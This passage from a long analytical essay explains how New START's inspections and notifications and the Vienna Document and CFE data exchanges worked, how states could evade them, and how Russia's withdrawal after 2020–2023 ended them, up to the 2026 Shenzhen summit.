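These figures assume that every missile, altered or not, has the same chance of selection. The host had several ways to upset that.

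The host could keep the altered missiles away from the base. A submarine base could have 70 percent of its missiles at sea before the inspecting side gained the right to go elsewhere. If the altered missiles were always among those at sea, checks at the base would never find them. If the host always kept half of them at sea, the effective share of altered missiles would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the chance of discovery in a year would fall from 65 percent to about 40 percent.

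The host could also try to make its missiles match its declaration after it learned that inspectors were coming. The notice named the airport, and each airport served a known group of bases, so the host could rule out some bases before the team landed. Once the team's leader named a base, the host had at most an hour before the freeze, which is very little time to remove warheads from missiles in scattered silos. But the team might not arrive for another day, and until then the other side could use only its satellites to check that the host was observing the freeze.

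Inspectors would probably still find the altered missiles if the host kept them all at one base. Suppose the host had ten bases with 40 missiles each, and all 40 altered missiles were at the same base. The treaty let a side inspect no more than two bases twice in one year, so ten inspections had to cover at least eight different bases. If the inspecting side chose them at random, it had at least an 80 percent chance of visiting the base with the altered missiles, where any missile it picked would be an altered one. But if inspectors regularly avoided one remote base, the host could safely keep the altered missiles there.

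The host wrote the list it handed over at the base after it knew which base the inspectors had chosen, and it did not have to report changes in warhead numbers between updates. A government with too many warheads could therefore have told the truth at the inspected base and gone on lying about the others. The missile the inspectors checked would have matched the list. They would have seen a higher total for that base than in the last update, but that might have had an innocent explanation. Random checks do not catch this kind of cheating, but analysts could catch it by adding up the totals from several visits and comparing them with the national figure.

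At air bases, Type One inspection teams looked at up to three bombers instead of a missile. If two of the ten visits went to air bases, eight missile checks remained. If one missile in ten had been altered, the chance of finding at least one of them then fell from 65 to 57 percent.

### How the methods worked together

A government could exceed the limits by adding warheads to declared missiles or building missiles it did not declare. Only inspectors could find extra warheads. Undeclared missiles leave more traces, and each verification method had some chance of finding them.

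Suppose that Russia moved a missile out of a declared factory without sending form 9. If an American satellite photographed the departure, analysts would find no message to match the picture. If cloud covered the factory, inspectors could still find the missile at its destination. At an ICBM base, for example, they could search the maintenance building, read the identifier on every missile there, and notice one that was not listed in the database. Without the database, they would not know that the missile was extra, because it would look like any other of its type.

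The United States stopped sending most of its own notifications in June 2023. The State Department said then that the main purpose of the notifications was to help each side verify the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). As under START I, both sides promised not to hide weapons from satellites, with exceptions for normal practice at ICBM bases and for weather shelters.

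If Russia had built a missile at a secret factory and kept it at a secret depot, neither the notifications nor the inspections would have revealed it. New START had no equivalent of START I's visits to suspect sites, and inspectors could go only to sites that were, or had once been, on the declared list.

Critics thought the negotiators had given up too much. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, listed measures the Obama administration had dropped, including the permanent monitors at missile factories, the ban on encrypting test data and the fixed warhead numbers for each missile type. In return, Smith argued, the United States got minor savings, less inconvenience for its military and more freedom to arrange its warheads.

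Monitors at the factory gate could count every missile that came out, while a 48-hour notice depends on the sender's honesty and on a satellite being able to look. Dropping the fixed warhead numbers gave each side a more accurate picture of the other's forces while inspections continued, but it also made confidence in the warhead total depend on those inspections continuing.

Both sides used nearly all of their inspection quotas until they halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. TASS reported that the two countries had carried out 328 in total by 1 February 2023, which is slightly more than nine years of full quotas at 36 a year. Nine years of Type One inspections gave each side up to 90 missile checks, enough for a 60 percent chance of detecting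 cheating that affected only one missile in a hundred, provided the cheating went on throughout.

The two sides had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, an average of nearly six a day for twelve years. TASS reported 25,311 and the State Department 25,449 as of the same date, a difference of less than 1 percent.

Even with these declarations and checks, neither side knew the other's exact warhead total on a given day. The State Department acknowledged in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* that full inspections, updates and notifications would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads in 2024. They would have reduced that uncertainty, and no other source could have supplied the same information.

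### What the public could learn

Three paragraphs of the treaty's Article VII governed publication. Under paragraph 5, a government could publish its own data whenever it liked, but it could publish data received from the other side only if both agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing commission. Paragraph 6 kept geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams confidential unless the commission decided otherwise. Paragraph 7 made an exception that let either side publish both countries' totals under the three limits.

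Inspectors could not talk publicly about what they had seen without the consent of both governments, even after they left the job. Journalists could cover an inspection team only at the airport.

These rules were much more restrictive than START I's, so Podvig's complaint about secrecy in 2011 applied to the treaty as well as to American policy. Paragraph 5 allowed the United States to publish its own detailed figures from the beginning, and it later released a declassified breakdown of its forces. It needed Moscow's agreement to publish Russia's figures, and Russia did not publish a breakdown of its own.

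The public got only three numbers on Russian forces, twice a year, and these could be hard to interpret. Russia's declared warheads rose from 1,400 in September 2013 to 1,512 six months later. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists judged the rise to be a temporary fluctuation and not a build-up, but the published totals did not show which missiles had caused it. American officials had the figures for every base, so they could find out which ones had.

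## Why did the New START exchange end, and what was lost?

The New START exchange broke down in stages over almost six years. Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to halt them because of the pandemic. They also stopped meeting in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The data updates and notifications continued for nearly three more years. In February 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, two days before it would have expired. Its terms allowed only one extension.

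Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Later that year the United States tried to restart inspections and commission meetings, and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine and other Western actions he called hostile. Russia formally notified Washington on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and the United Kingdom joined arms control talks. He later said that Russia would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

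Washington responded in kind. It withheld the data update due in March 2023, and from 1 June it withheld notifications, including those on the status of its missiles and launchers. It also refused to let Russian inspectors visit American bases. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

| Period | Inspections | Six-monthly data | New START notifications | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding from February 2018 |
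| March 2020 to February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| March to May 2023 | No | No | From the United States only | Russia promised to observe them |
| June 2023 to February 2026 | No | No | None from Russia, few from the United States | Russia promised to observe them |
| Since 5 February 2026 | No | No | No | Russia observes them if the United States does |

### The legal dispute

Russia cited its suspension of the treaty as the reason for sending no data. In a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023, the United States told Russia that the suspension had no legal effect. In the US view, Russia was still bound by the whole treaty, and every missed update was a new violation. The United States called its own withholding of data a lawful countermeasure, a step that would normally break a treaty but that international law permits in response to another state's breach.

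International law lets a state suspend a treaty on certain grounds, chiefly a serious breach by the other party or a fundamental change in the circumstances on which the agreement was based. Arming Ukraine did not breach New START, which dealt only with long-range nuclear forces. Moscow has a better argument that circumstances changed, but the change must radically alter what the treaty requires of the state. Russia's obligation to admit ten American inspectors to a missile base was the same in 2023 as in 2011. Russia could reply that in 2023 the inspectors came from a country that was arming its enemy.

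The Bilateral Consultative Commission was the proper forum for this dispute. The United States proposed an emergency session in March 2023, but Russia refused because it had suspended the treaty.

### What Washington could still judge

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, shows what the declarations had contributed. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits that year. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. It therefore could not certify that Russia was complying, although it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security. This was the third annual report in a row in which the department could not confirm that Russia had kept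 to the warhead limit.

The department did not explain publicly how it reached either judgement, but the difference between them fits what satellites can detect. To go far above the limit, Russia would have had to deploy many more missiles or add warheads at many bases. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but that this would take many months because the submarines would have to return to port one at a time. Refilling 50 empty American silos would probably take several years. Russia faces similar constraints. Satellites would probably photograph some of the work on that scale, because it involves opening silos, bringing submarines into port and moving warheads.

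A small excess may not leave any such trace. Suppose Russia has 1,500 warheads deployed when a submarine returns from a long overhaul and the crew loads 16 missiles. Three warheads on each missile would bring the total to 1,548, just under the limit of 1,550, while four would bring it to 1,564, which is 14 over. A satellite may well photograph the submarine being loaded, but Washington would have needed the next data update and an inspection to tell which total was correct.

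The Federation of American Scientists cites the finding of a possible excess as evidence of how capable national technical means are. That is fair, since the analysts got close to the true figure without current data from Moscow. But they could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit, as would be expected from an estimate whose margin of error included it. They could also draw on earlier declarations and nine years of inspections, but that knowledge was going out of date. By the start of 2024, the last inspection was nearly four years old and the last Russian update more than a year old.

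### What else was lost

Inspections also taught each side's intelligence services how the other organised and ran its nuclear forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that without inspections, intelligence agencies would replace narrow estimates of Russian forces with wide ranges. Commanders planning against the top of the range would then "probably ask for more stuff". Ending the exchange may therefore raise American defence spending even if Russia adds no warheads.

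That matters more now that both sides can legally expand. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add 200 to 300 warheads to its submarines and about 400 to its ICBMs. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with New START, with the work to begin after 1 March 2026. Each government will have to estimate how far the other has gone with such plans.

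Each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites also expired. If an American early-warning satellite stops working, analysts can no longer assume that a treaty bars Russia from interfering with it, and they may suspect the start of an attack.

Both sides also lost the commission as a place to take technical complaints, and they are losing the people who knew how to use it. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said that disagreements over technical details were inevitable however carefully the negotiators drafted the text. Elliott added that experienced inspectors and negotiators used to train their successors, but that this had stopped. He thought the practice could be restored, but that working relationships with the other side matter a great deal and take time to form.

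### Was the treaty at fault, or the war?

In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's decision to extend New START "naive" and argued that unenforceable agreements only undermine American security. Others said that without inspections New START was already a "zombie" treaty. They object that the exchange depends on the goodwill of the state it is meant to check. A government can share its data while relations are tolerable and stop when they turn hostile, which is when its rival most needs the information.

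The record from 2011 to 2020 is strong evidence that such an exchange has some effect. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and inspectors used nearly all their visits. Relations were not always good in that period, but Russia still sent the six-monthly update due in March 2014, the month it annexed Crimea. When Russia stopped cooperating, the United States kept what it had learned in those nine years.

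The exchange continued through the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia refused inspections in 2022 but kept sending data and notifications until it announced the suspension. Inspections may have been harder to sustain because they put an opponent's officers on a military base, while a notification is only a message between two offices.

Putin's reasons for the suspension also point to the wider conflict. His main condition concerned Ukraine, and he did not ask for different counting rules or fewer inspections. His demand to include France and Britain did concern the treaty's scope, but the treaty had excluded them since 2010 and Russia had taken part anyway. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, told TASS in 2023 that Moscow could not discuss the subject "in the mode of so-called compartmentalization". He meant that Washington wanted to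 settle the nuclear questions it cared about while setting aside matters Russia considered just as important.

The war explains why Russia stopped, but the treaty's design made it easy to stop. Russia could end the exchange and still tell the world that it was respecting the limits. The United States could respond only by withholding its own data, which Russia had already shown it was willing to do without. Putin may have cut off the data rather than abandon the limits because Washington would miss the data and he wanted to keep the ceiling on American forces. The critics are right that a country cannot rely on an exchange like this during a serious conflict. That is a reason to have other sources of information as well, as the United States always did.

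Under the treaty's terms, the exchange would have ended on 5 February 2026 even if Russia had returned to full compliance in 2025, unless the two governments had made a new agreement.

### From the Russian offer to Shenzhen

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in an interview published in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires". The day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said that Washington had not formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Axios reported that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding at talks in Abu Dhabi. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials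 did not.

Gottemoeller saw a practical reason to accept, warning the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. Some experts replied that extending limits was useless if neither side could verify them. The American experience in 2024 suggests that they overstated the point, since Washington could still have noticed a large Russian build-up, though it could not have settled a dispute over a few dozen warheads.

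Trump said instead that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that American diplomacy would aim to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones New START had left out, and address the growth of China's arsenal. China's ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Five days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Without declarations, Moscow has to judge whether the United States is within those limits from its own intelligence and whatever Washington publishes.

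One older exchange has survived. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow warn each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles. In August 2026, the Russian foreign ministry dismissed as legally unsound an appeal by 41 countries for all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. But it said that Russia already gives the United States such notifications on a reciprocal basis, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports. The ministry did not mention a separate 1989 agreement on notice of major strategic exercises. Launch notices protect both sides from mistaking a test for an attack, but they contain almost nothing about how many missiles or warheads a country has.

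Russian officials gave mixed signals about new talks during 2026. In June Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed American interest in discussing some nuclear issues, but a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков*, 2026). On 20 October he told reporters that he saw no preconditions for resuming arms control talks (RIA Novosti's *Рябков*, 2026). The same day Peskov said the two countries should resume their dialogue on strategic stability.

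A month later Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement of 19 November, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The statement sets no limits on weapons and includes no commitment to exchange data or allow inspections. In Reuters' story on the summit, Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the reaffirmation but added, "We need much more than rhetoric".

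Beijing showed one small sign of flexibility. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. Earlier talks of this kind have not lasted. Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, and China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

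## What did the Vienna Document make European states declare, and why did it break down?

While Washington and Moscow were exchanging lists of missiles, they also belonged to a much larger exchange of data on tanks, guns and soldiers. Under the Vienna Document, governments from Canada to Kyrgyzstan describe their armies and air forces to one another every December. Russia took part for about thirty years and stopped after it invaded Ukraine.

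The Vienna Document had a legally binding counterpart, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). According to the OSCE, a conference in Vienna from 1986 to 1989 set up two parallel negotiations. One, on military openness, led to the Vienna Document. In the other, the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated about their conventional forces and produced CFE in November 1990. Both agreements involved exchanging similar data, but CFE also limited how many weapons each side could keep. When Russia stopped observing CFE in 2007, the Vienna Document became the main source of declared figures on Russia's army.

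### What each state declares

Under the current edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), each state sends all the others a description of its forces by 15 December, valid from 1 January. The description shows the chain of command down to brigades and regiments for land forces, and down to wings and air regiments for air forces. For each unit, it lists the name, parent formation, peacetime location, authorised number of personnel and major weapons by type.

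The exchange covers Europe as far as the Urals, as well as the former Soviet states of the Caucasus and Central Asia, so Russia does not have to declare its units in Siberia, and the United States declares only its forces in Europe. Neither has to list warships or nuclear missiles.

Each state also reports by 15 December which major weapons it plans to deploy in the coming year. A state that introduces a new type of tank or aircraft must supply technical data and photographs, and must show the weapon to the other states within a year. Each state must also submit a separate report on defence planning within three months of approving its military budget, covering its defence policy, planned changes to its forces, past spending and the new budget.

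Governments first have to collect these figures from their own units. In Britain, an arms control unit runs an annual census for the CFE exchange and directs every military formation to report its equipment, according to the UK government's *Background Quality Report* (2016). Neutral countries also take part in the Vienna Document. The Swiss diplomatic archive, Dodis, lists Switzerland's first submission, from March 1991, as *Vienna Document 1990. Switzerland. Annual Exchange of Military Information* (1991).

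### One brigade's entry

The table shows what a government would declare about an imaginary brigade. The CFE column follows the blank forms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information*.

| | Vienna Document | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 7th Mechanised Brigade | 7th Mechanised Brigade, with a permanent record number |
| Reports to | 2nd Division | 2nd Division, 1st Army Corps |
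| Status | Active | Not required |
| Peacetime location | Exact place name or coordinates | Place name and coordinates to the nearest 10 seconds |
| Authorised personnel | 3,200 | Not required |
| Battle tanks | 44 | 44 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 90 | 90 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 35 | 35 |
| Anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles | 12 | Not required |
| Artillery of 100 mm or more | 24 | 24 |
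| Armoured vehicles that lay bridges | 3 | 3 |

Ten seconds of latitude is about 300 metres, so CFE coordinates were about six times as precise as START I's. States could accept this because a brigade's barracks are hard to hide, and the tanks would leave them in a war. The entry also omits much of what determines whether the brigade can fight, such as its ammunition and training. The personnel figure is the number of soldiers the brigade is supposed to have in peacetime, which may be well above the number actually there.

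CFE added updates during the year. A state had to report within five days if a unit's holdings in any category the treaty limited had changed by 10 percent or more since the last annual exchange, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*. For a brigade with 44 tanks, a gain or loss of five required a report. A state also had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in the organisation of its forces.

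### Visits and inspections

The Vienna Document provides for two kinds of check. On an evaluation visit, foreign officers spend a day at one unit and check it against what the state declared. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has declared, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. On an inspection, a team of up to four has 48 hours to search a chosen area for a large exercise that the host should have announced. A state has to accept only three inspections a year, and no more than one from any single country. The host can keep visitors out of sensitive places on either kind of check.

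These quotas are small. A state with 240 units accepts four evaluation visits a year. If one in ten of its entries is false and the visitors choose units at random, they have a 34 percent chance of visiting at least one falsely declared unit that year. All the other participating states share those four visits, though they also share the reports. A state has to accept only three inspections a year, and its allies can use them up early, leaving none for its rivals during the autumn exercises.

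### When a state must announce an exercise

Large exercises can hide preparations for an attack, so the Vienna Document requires states to give notice of them, normally at least 42 days ahead. It sets one group of thresholds for giving notice and a slightly higher group for inviting observers. Each requirement applies if an exercise reaches any one of the thresholds in its group.

| | Notice required | Observers invited |
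|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The Stockholm Document of 1986 had set the notice threshold at 13,000 troops, so the Vienna Document's rule was stricter. But two provisions left room for evasion. The figures apply to forces in the same exercise under a single operational command, so a government that holds several exercises at once can count each separately. And if the troops themselves receive no warning, the state need only report the exercise when it starts, and need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Armies need this exemption to test whether their units can respond at short notice, but it can also cover a sudden concentration of troops near a border.

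A state worried by another state's military activity that seems unusual, whatever its size, can demand an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other government or with all the participating states.

### CFE's first exchange

CFE limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Los Angeles Times (1990) gave the ceilings for each alliance as 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Weapons above the ceilings had to be destroyed, so a state could reduce the number it had to destroy by declaring fewer than it had.

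On 18 November 1990, the day before the leaders signed the treaty in Paris, delegates stacked their countries' data books on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and collected everyone else's. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, said the scene had the "aura of a bazaar", according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Within days, Western governments were questioning the Soviet book. American officials told President George Bush that it left out 20,000 to 40,000 weapons, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks.

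Soviet diplomats replied that their army had been withdrawing equipment from Europe for two years. They said it had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks, and had sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had already described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent figures to the American secretary of state, James Baker, on 13 October.

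The table compares the Soviet Union's figures for its ground equipment in the treaty area with the amounts it could keep. The last two columns show how much it would have had to remove based on its August and November holdings.

| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Soviet limit | Cut from August figure | Cut from November figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 13,150 | 11,748 | 7,544 |
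| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 13,175 | 5,125 | 653 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 20,000 | 12,320 | 9,348 |

In the three and a half months before the signing, the Soviet Union reduced the cuts it would have to make under the treaty by about 40 percent, from 29,193 weapons to 17,545. The required cut in artillery fell almost to zero. The Los Angeles Times still printed the higher figures the day after the signing. Moving the equipment broke no rule because the treaty was not yet in force, but much of it still existed and could have been brought back by rail.

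The withdrawals also reduced the number of inspections. Under CFE, a state's inspection quota depended on how many "objects of verification", such as regiments and depots, it had declared. In early October the Soviet ambassador Oleg Grinevsky had told other diplomats to expect 1,600 Soviet objects, but the November data listed fewer than 1,000. In the treaty's first 120 days, each state had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its declared objects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, a US Senate report. The Soviet obligation for that period therefore fell from about 320 inspections to fewer than 200.

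In January 1991 American intelligence concluded that the true discrepancy was probably 2,000 to 3,000 weapons, or at most about 4 percent of the 71,645 that Moscow had declared. The original American estimate of the discrepancy had been roughly ten times too high, probably because it did not yet account for equipment being moved east. The Soviet declaration was therefore more accurate than the earlier American estimate, at least on the total.

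### The reassigned units

A more serious dispute concerned equipment that had stayed in Europe. The Soviet military had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and assigned other weapons to a new coastal defence force. It then argued that CFE did not cover naval units, so their equipment was exempt from the limits and inspections. It also excluded armoured personnel carriers belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled land-based nuclear missiles.

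| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

These figures come from the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which eventually settled the matter. The numbers were small compared with the amount of equipment beyond the Urals, but if Moscow could exempt a tank by giving it to the navy, the limit on tanks would have little effect.

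In December 1990 the chief American CFE negotiator, James Woolsey, went to Moscow to object to the exemptions in the Soviet data. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to change them, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted updated data with all the exemptions still in them. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. When a new Soviet foreign minister asked him to reconsider in March, Baker answered that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules", as the Federation of American Scientists records.

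Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington in May with a compromise, and the Soviet Union made it legally binding in its statement of 14 June. The naval and coastal units kept their weapons, but the weapons counted towards the Soviet limits. To offset them, Moscow accepted additional cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, and agreed to supply the same detailed data on these units as on the rest of its army. Inspectors could request access to the units only through challenge inspections, which a host had more freedom to refuse. The rocket forces' vehicles stayed outside the limits, partly because the United States wanted Soviet nuclear weapons well guarded if the country became unstable.

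Moscow also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995. It promised to leave enough visible evidence to confirm the work by satellite.

The settlement depended on American pressure as well as the data. Gorbachev wanted the CFE treaty in force, and Bush could refuse to submit it for ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the terms between themselves, and Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained about being left out. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1991, and all the signatories had ratified it by October 1992. The parties eventually destroyed or converted more than 70,000 weapons.

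### The end of CFE

CFE had divided Europe into two groups of states, and by 1999 members of the eastern group had begun joining NATO. The parties signed an adapted treaty that year with limits for each country instead of each alliance. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia argued that it had done what was necessary. It also objected that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, had no CFE limits, and that NATO's enlargement might push it above its agreed totals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, calls the argument about enlargement false.

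The complaint about the Baltic states was stronger, because the treaty would not have covered allied forces stationed there. But the adapted treaty was the obvious way to bring new countries in, and the presence of Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia was blocking it.

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in December 2007 and stopped sending data and receiving inspectors. The other parties kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, hoping it would return, until the United States and its allies stopped in November 2011. Russia formally left in November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty then suspended their participation.

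### Why nobody could update the Vienna Document

Western governments wanted the Vienna Document to make up for some of what they lost when Russia suspended CFE in 2007. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, links the suspension to their calls to modernise the document. The Vienna quotas were a poor substitute, since the Soviet Union alone would have received more inspections in CFE's first four months than the Vienna Document allows in one country in ten years.

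Some states already considered the 2011 edition inadequate when they adopted it. At the meeting on 30 November 2011, one delegation said it was time to "change up a gear" and listed further proposals (OSCE journal, 2011). The participating states agreed on some additions in 2012 and 2013, but every state must consent to any change, so Russia could block a new edition on its own.

The states normally issue a new edition every five years. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Russia has prevented this since 2016. Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of changes in 2019, and Russia rejected it outright. Western governments wanted lower exercise thresholds, more inspections and more openness about snap exercises. Russian officials said they could not discuss more openness while NATO pursued a policy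 of military containment against Russia. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* adds that Russian negotiators wanted to keep applying the 2011 text with the later additions.

In 2021 the forum in Vienna that oversees the document held a special meeting on reissuing it, but no new edition followed. The OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting* lists statements by Britain, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France and Russia.

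Russia also had a military reason to resist. Stricter rules for exercises near NATO's eastern border would have affected Russia more than most of the states proposing them, and it already had ways to avoid the existing rules.

### Exercises below the thresholds

On 26 February 2014, as Russian troops without insignia were taking over Crimea, Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. Because the troops had officially received no warning, Russia did not have to give the 42 days' notice that the Vienna Document normally requires.

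Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, a large joint exercise. That was 300 below the level at which the full rules required them to invite observers. Western estimates ranged from about 60,000 to 100,000 because they included other, simultaneous Russian exercises, which Russia treated as separate. The rules counted troops together only if they were under a single command, so Russia's position was hard to disprove from outside, even if all the exercises served one plan.

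In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise, Union Resolve. They said it was within the Vienna Document's limits, while NATO estimated that about 30,000 Russian troops had arrived in Belarus. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but Belarus announced that day that the troops would stay. Four days later some of them crossed into Ukraine.

The checks did produce results earlier in the conflict. According to *Vienna Document*, states had carried out 19 verification visits in Ukraine and five in Russia by October 2014, and Ukrainians took part in some of those in Russia. But the visitors could not enter areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, where they had most to learn. In April 2014, separatists in the eastern Ukrainian town of Sloviansk seized a German-led team visiting under the document and held most of its members for eight days.

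### The unanswered requests

In April 2021, when Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, the Ukrainian government asked for an explanation under the rule on unusual military activity. Russia said nothing unusual was happening and did not attend the meeting Ukraine called on 10 April.

The next winter's build-up was larger. In January 2022 Russia refused an inspection Latvia had requested, and it temporarily stopped carrying out the document, citing the pandemic. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania sent a request to Belarus on 10 February about the exercise there, and Ukraine sent one to Russia the next day. On 13 February the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that the 48 hours had passed without an answer and asked for a meeting. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

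A government with innocent plans has a reason to explain them, so Russia's silence was some evidence of its intentions. The evidence was weak, because Russia had also avoided the talks in 2021 and had not invaded then. By February 2022 the United States had publicly warned, based on its own intelligence, that an attack was likely. The Vienna Document gave Ukraine an agreed way to ask Russia to explain its plans, and it let every other state see that Russia had not answered. But it did not give any state the power to send inspectors to the border against Russia's will.

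### Russia leaves the exchange

Russia has not implemented the Vienna Document since March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. It then refused to send its annual data for 2023. Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of its delegation in Vienna, cited the principle of reciprocity, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). He complained that Ukraine had also declined to take part that year, and that the Netherlands had removed Russia from the list of states that receive information about Dutch forces. Russia suspended New START the same winter.

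The OSCE still asks Russia for its data. In May 2025 the chair of the OSCE's forum, the Estonian ambassador Kaja Tael, sent three letters asking why Russia had not submitted information for 2024. One concerned the Vienna Document's report on defence planning, and another concerned the Global Exchange of Military Information, a related OSCE exchange that also covers forces outside Europe. Russia replied in *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments* (Kravchenko, 2025), a statement by a member of its delegation.

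Kravchenko gave two reasons. He said that Russian data would reach states that were not meeting their own commitments to Russia. He also said that Russia's opponents had repeatedly passed information about Russian military and civilian sites to a "third party", which had used it for "terrorist strikes". He plainly meant Ukraine. He supported the complaint about reciprocity with a long list from 2025:

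| Message due to Russia in 2025 | Not sent | Sent late |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar of next year's military activities | Czechia, Ukraine | Bosnia and Herzegovina, France, Greece, Ireland, Slovakia |
| Events in the current year | Czechia, France, Slovakia, Ukraine | Greece, Ireland, United States |
| Evaluation quotas | Czechia, Ireland, Ukraine | Twelve states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States |

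The German government says that the document still binds all 57 states, and it blames Russia for blocking the updates and then abandoning its commitments during an illegal war. The dates favour the German account. Kravchenko lists actions that other states took three years after Russia had stopped taking part, so those actions cannot explain why Russia stopped. He also accused Ukraine of breaking some 20 provisions in 2014, but Russia kept exchanging data for years afterwards. In a later statement to the OSCE, Russia acknowledged that it had kept reporting "for some time" after it believed Western states had begun to undermine the system.

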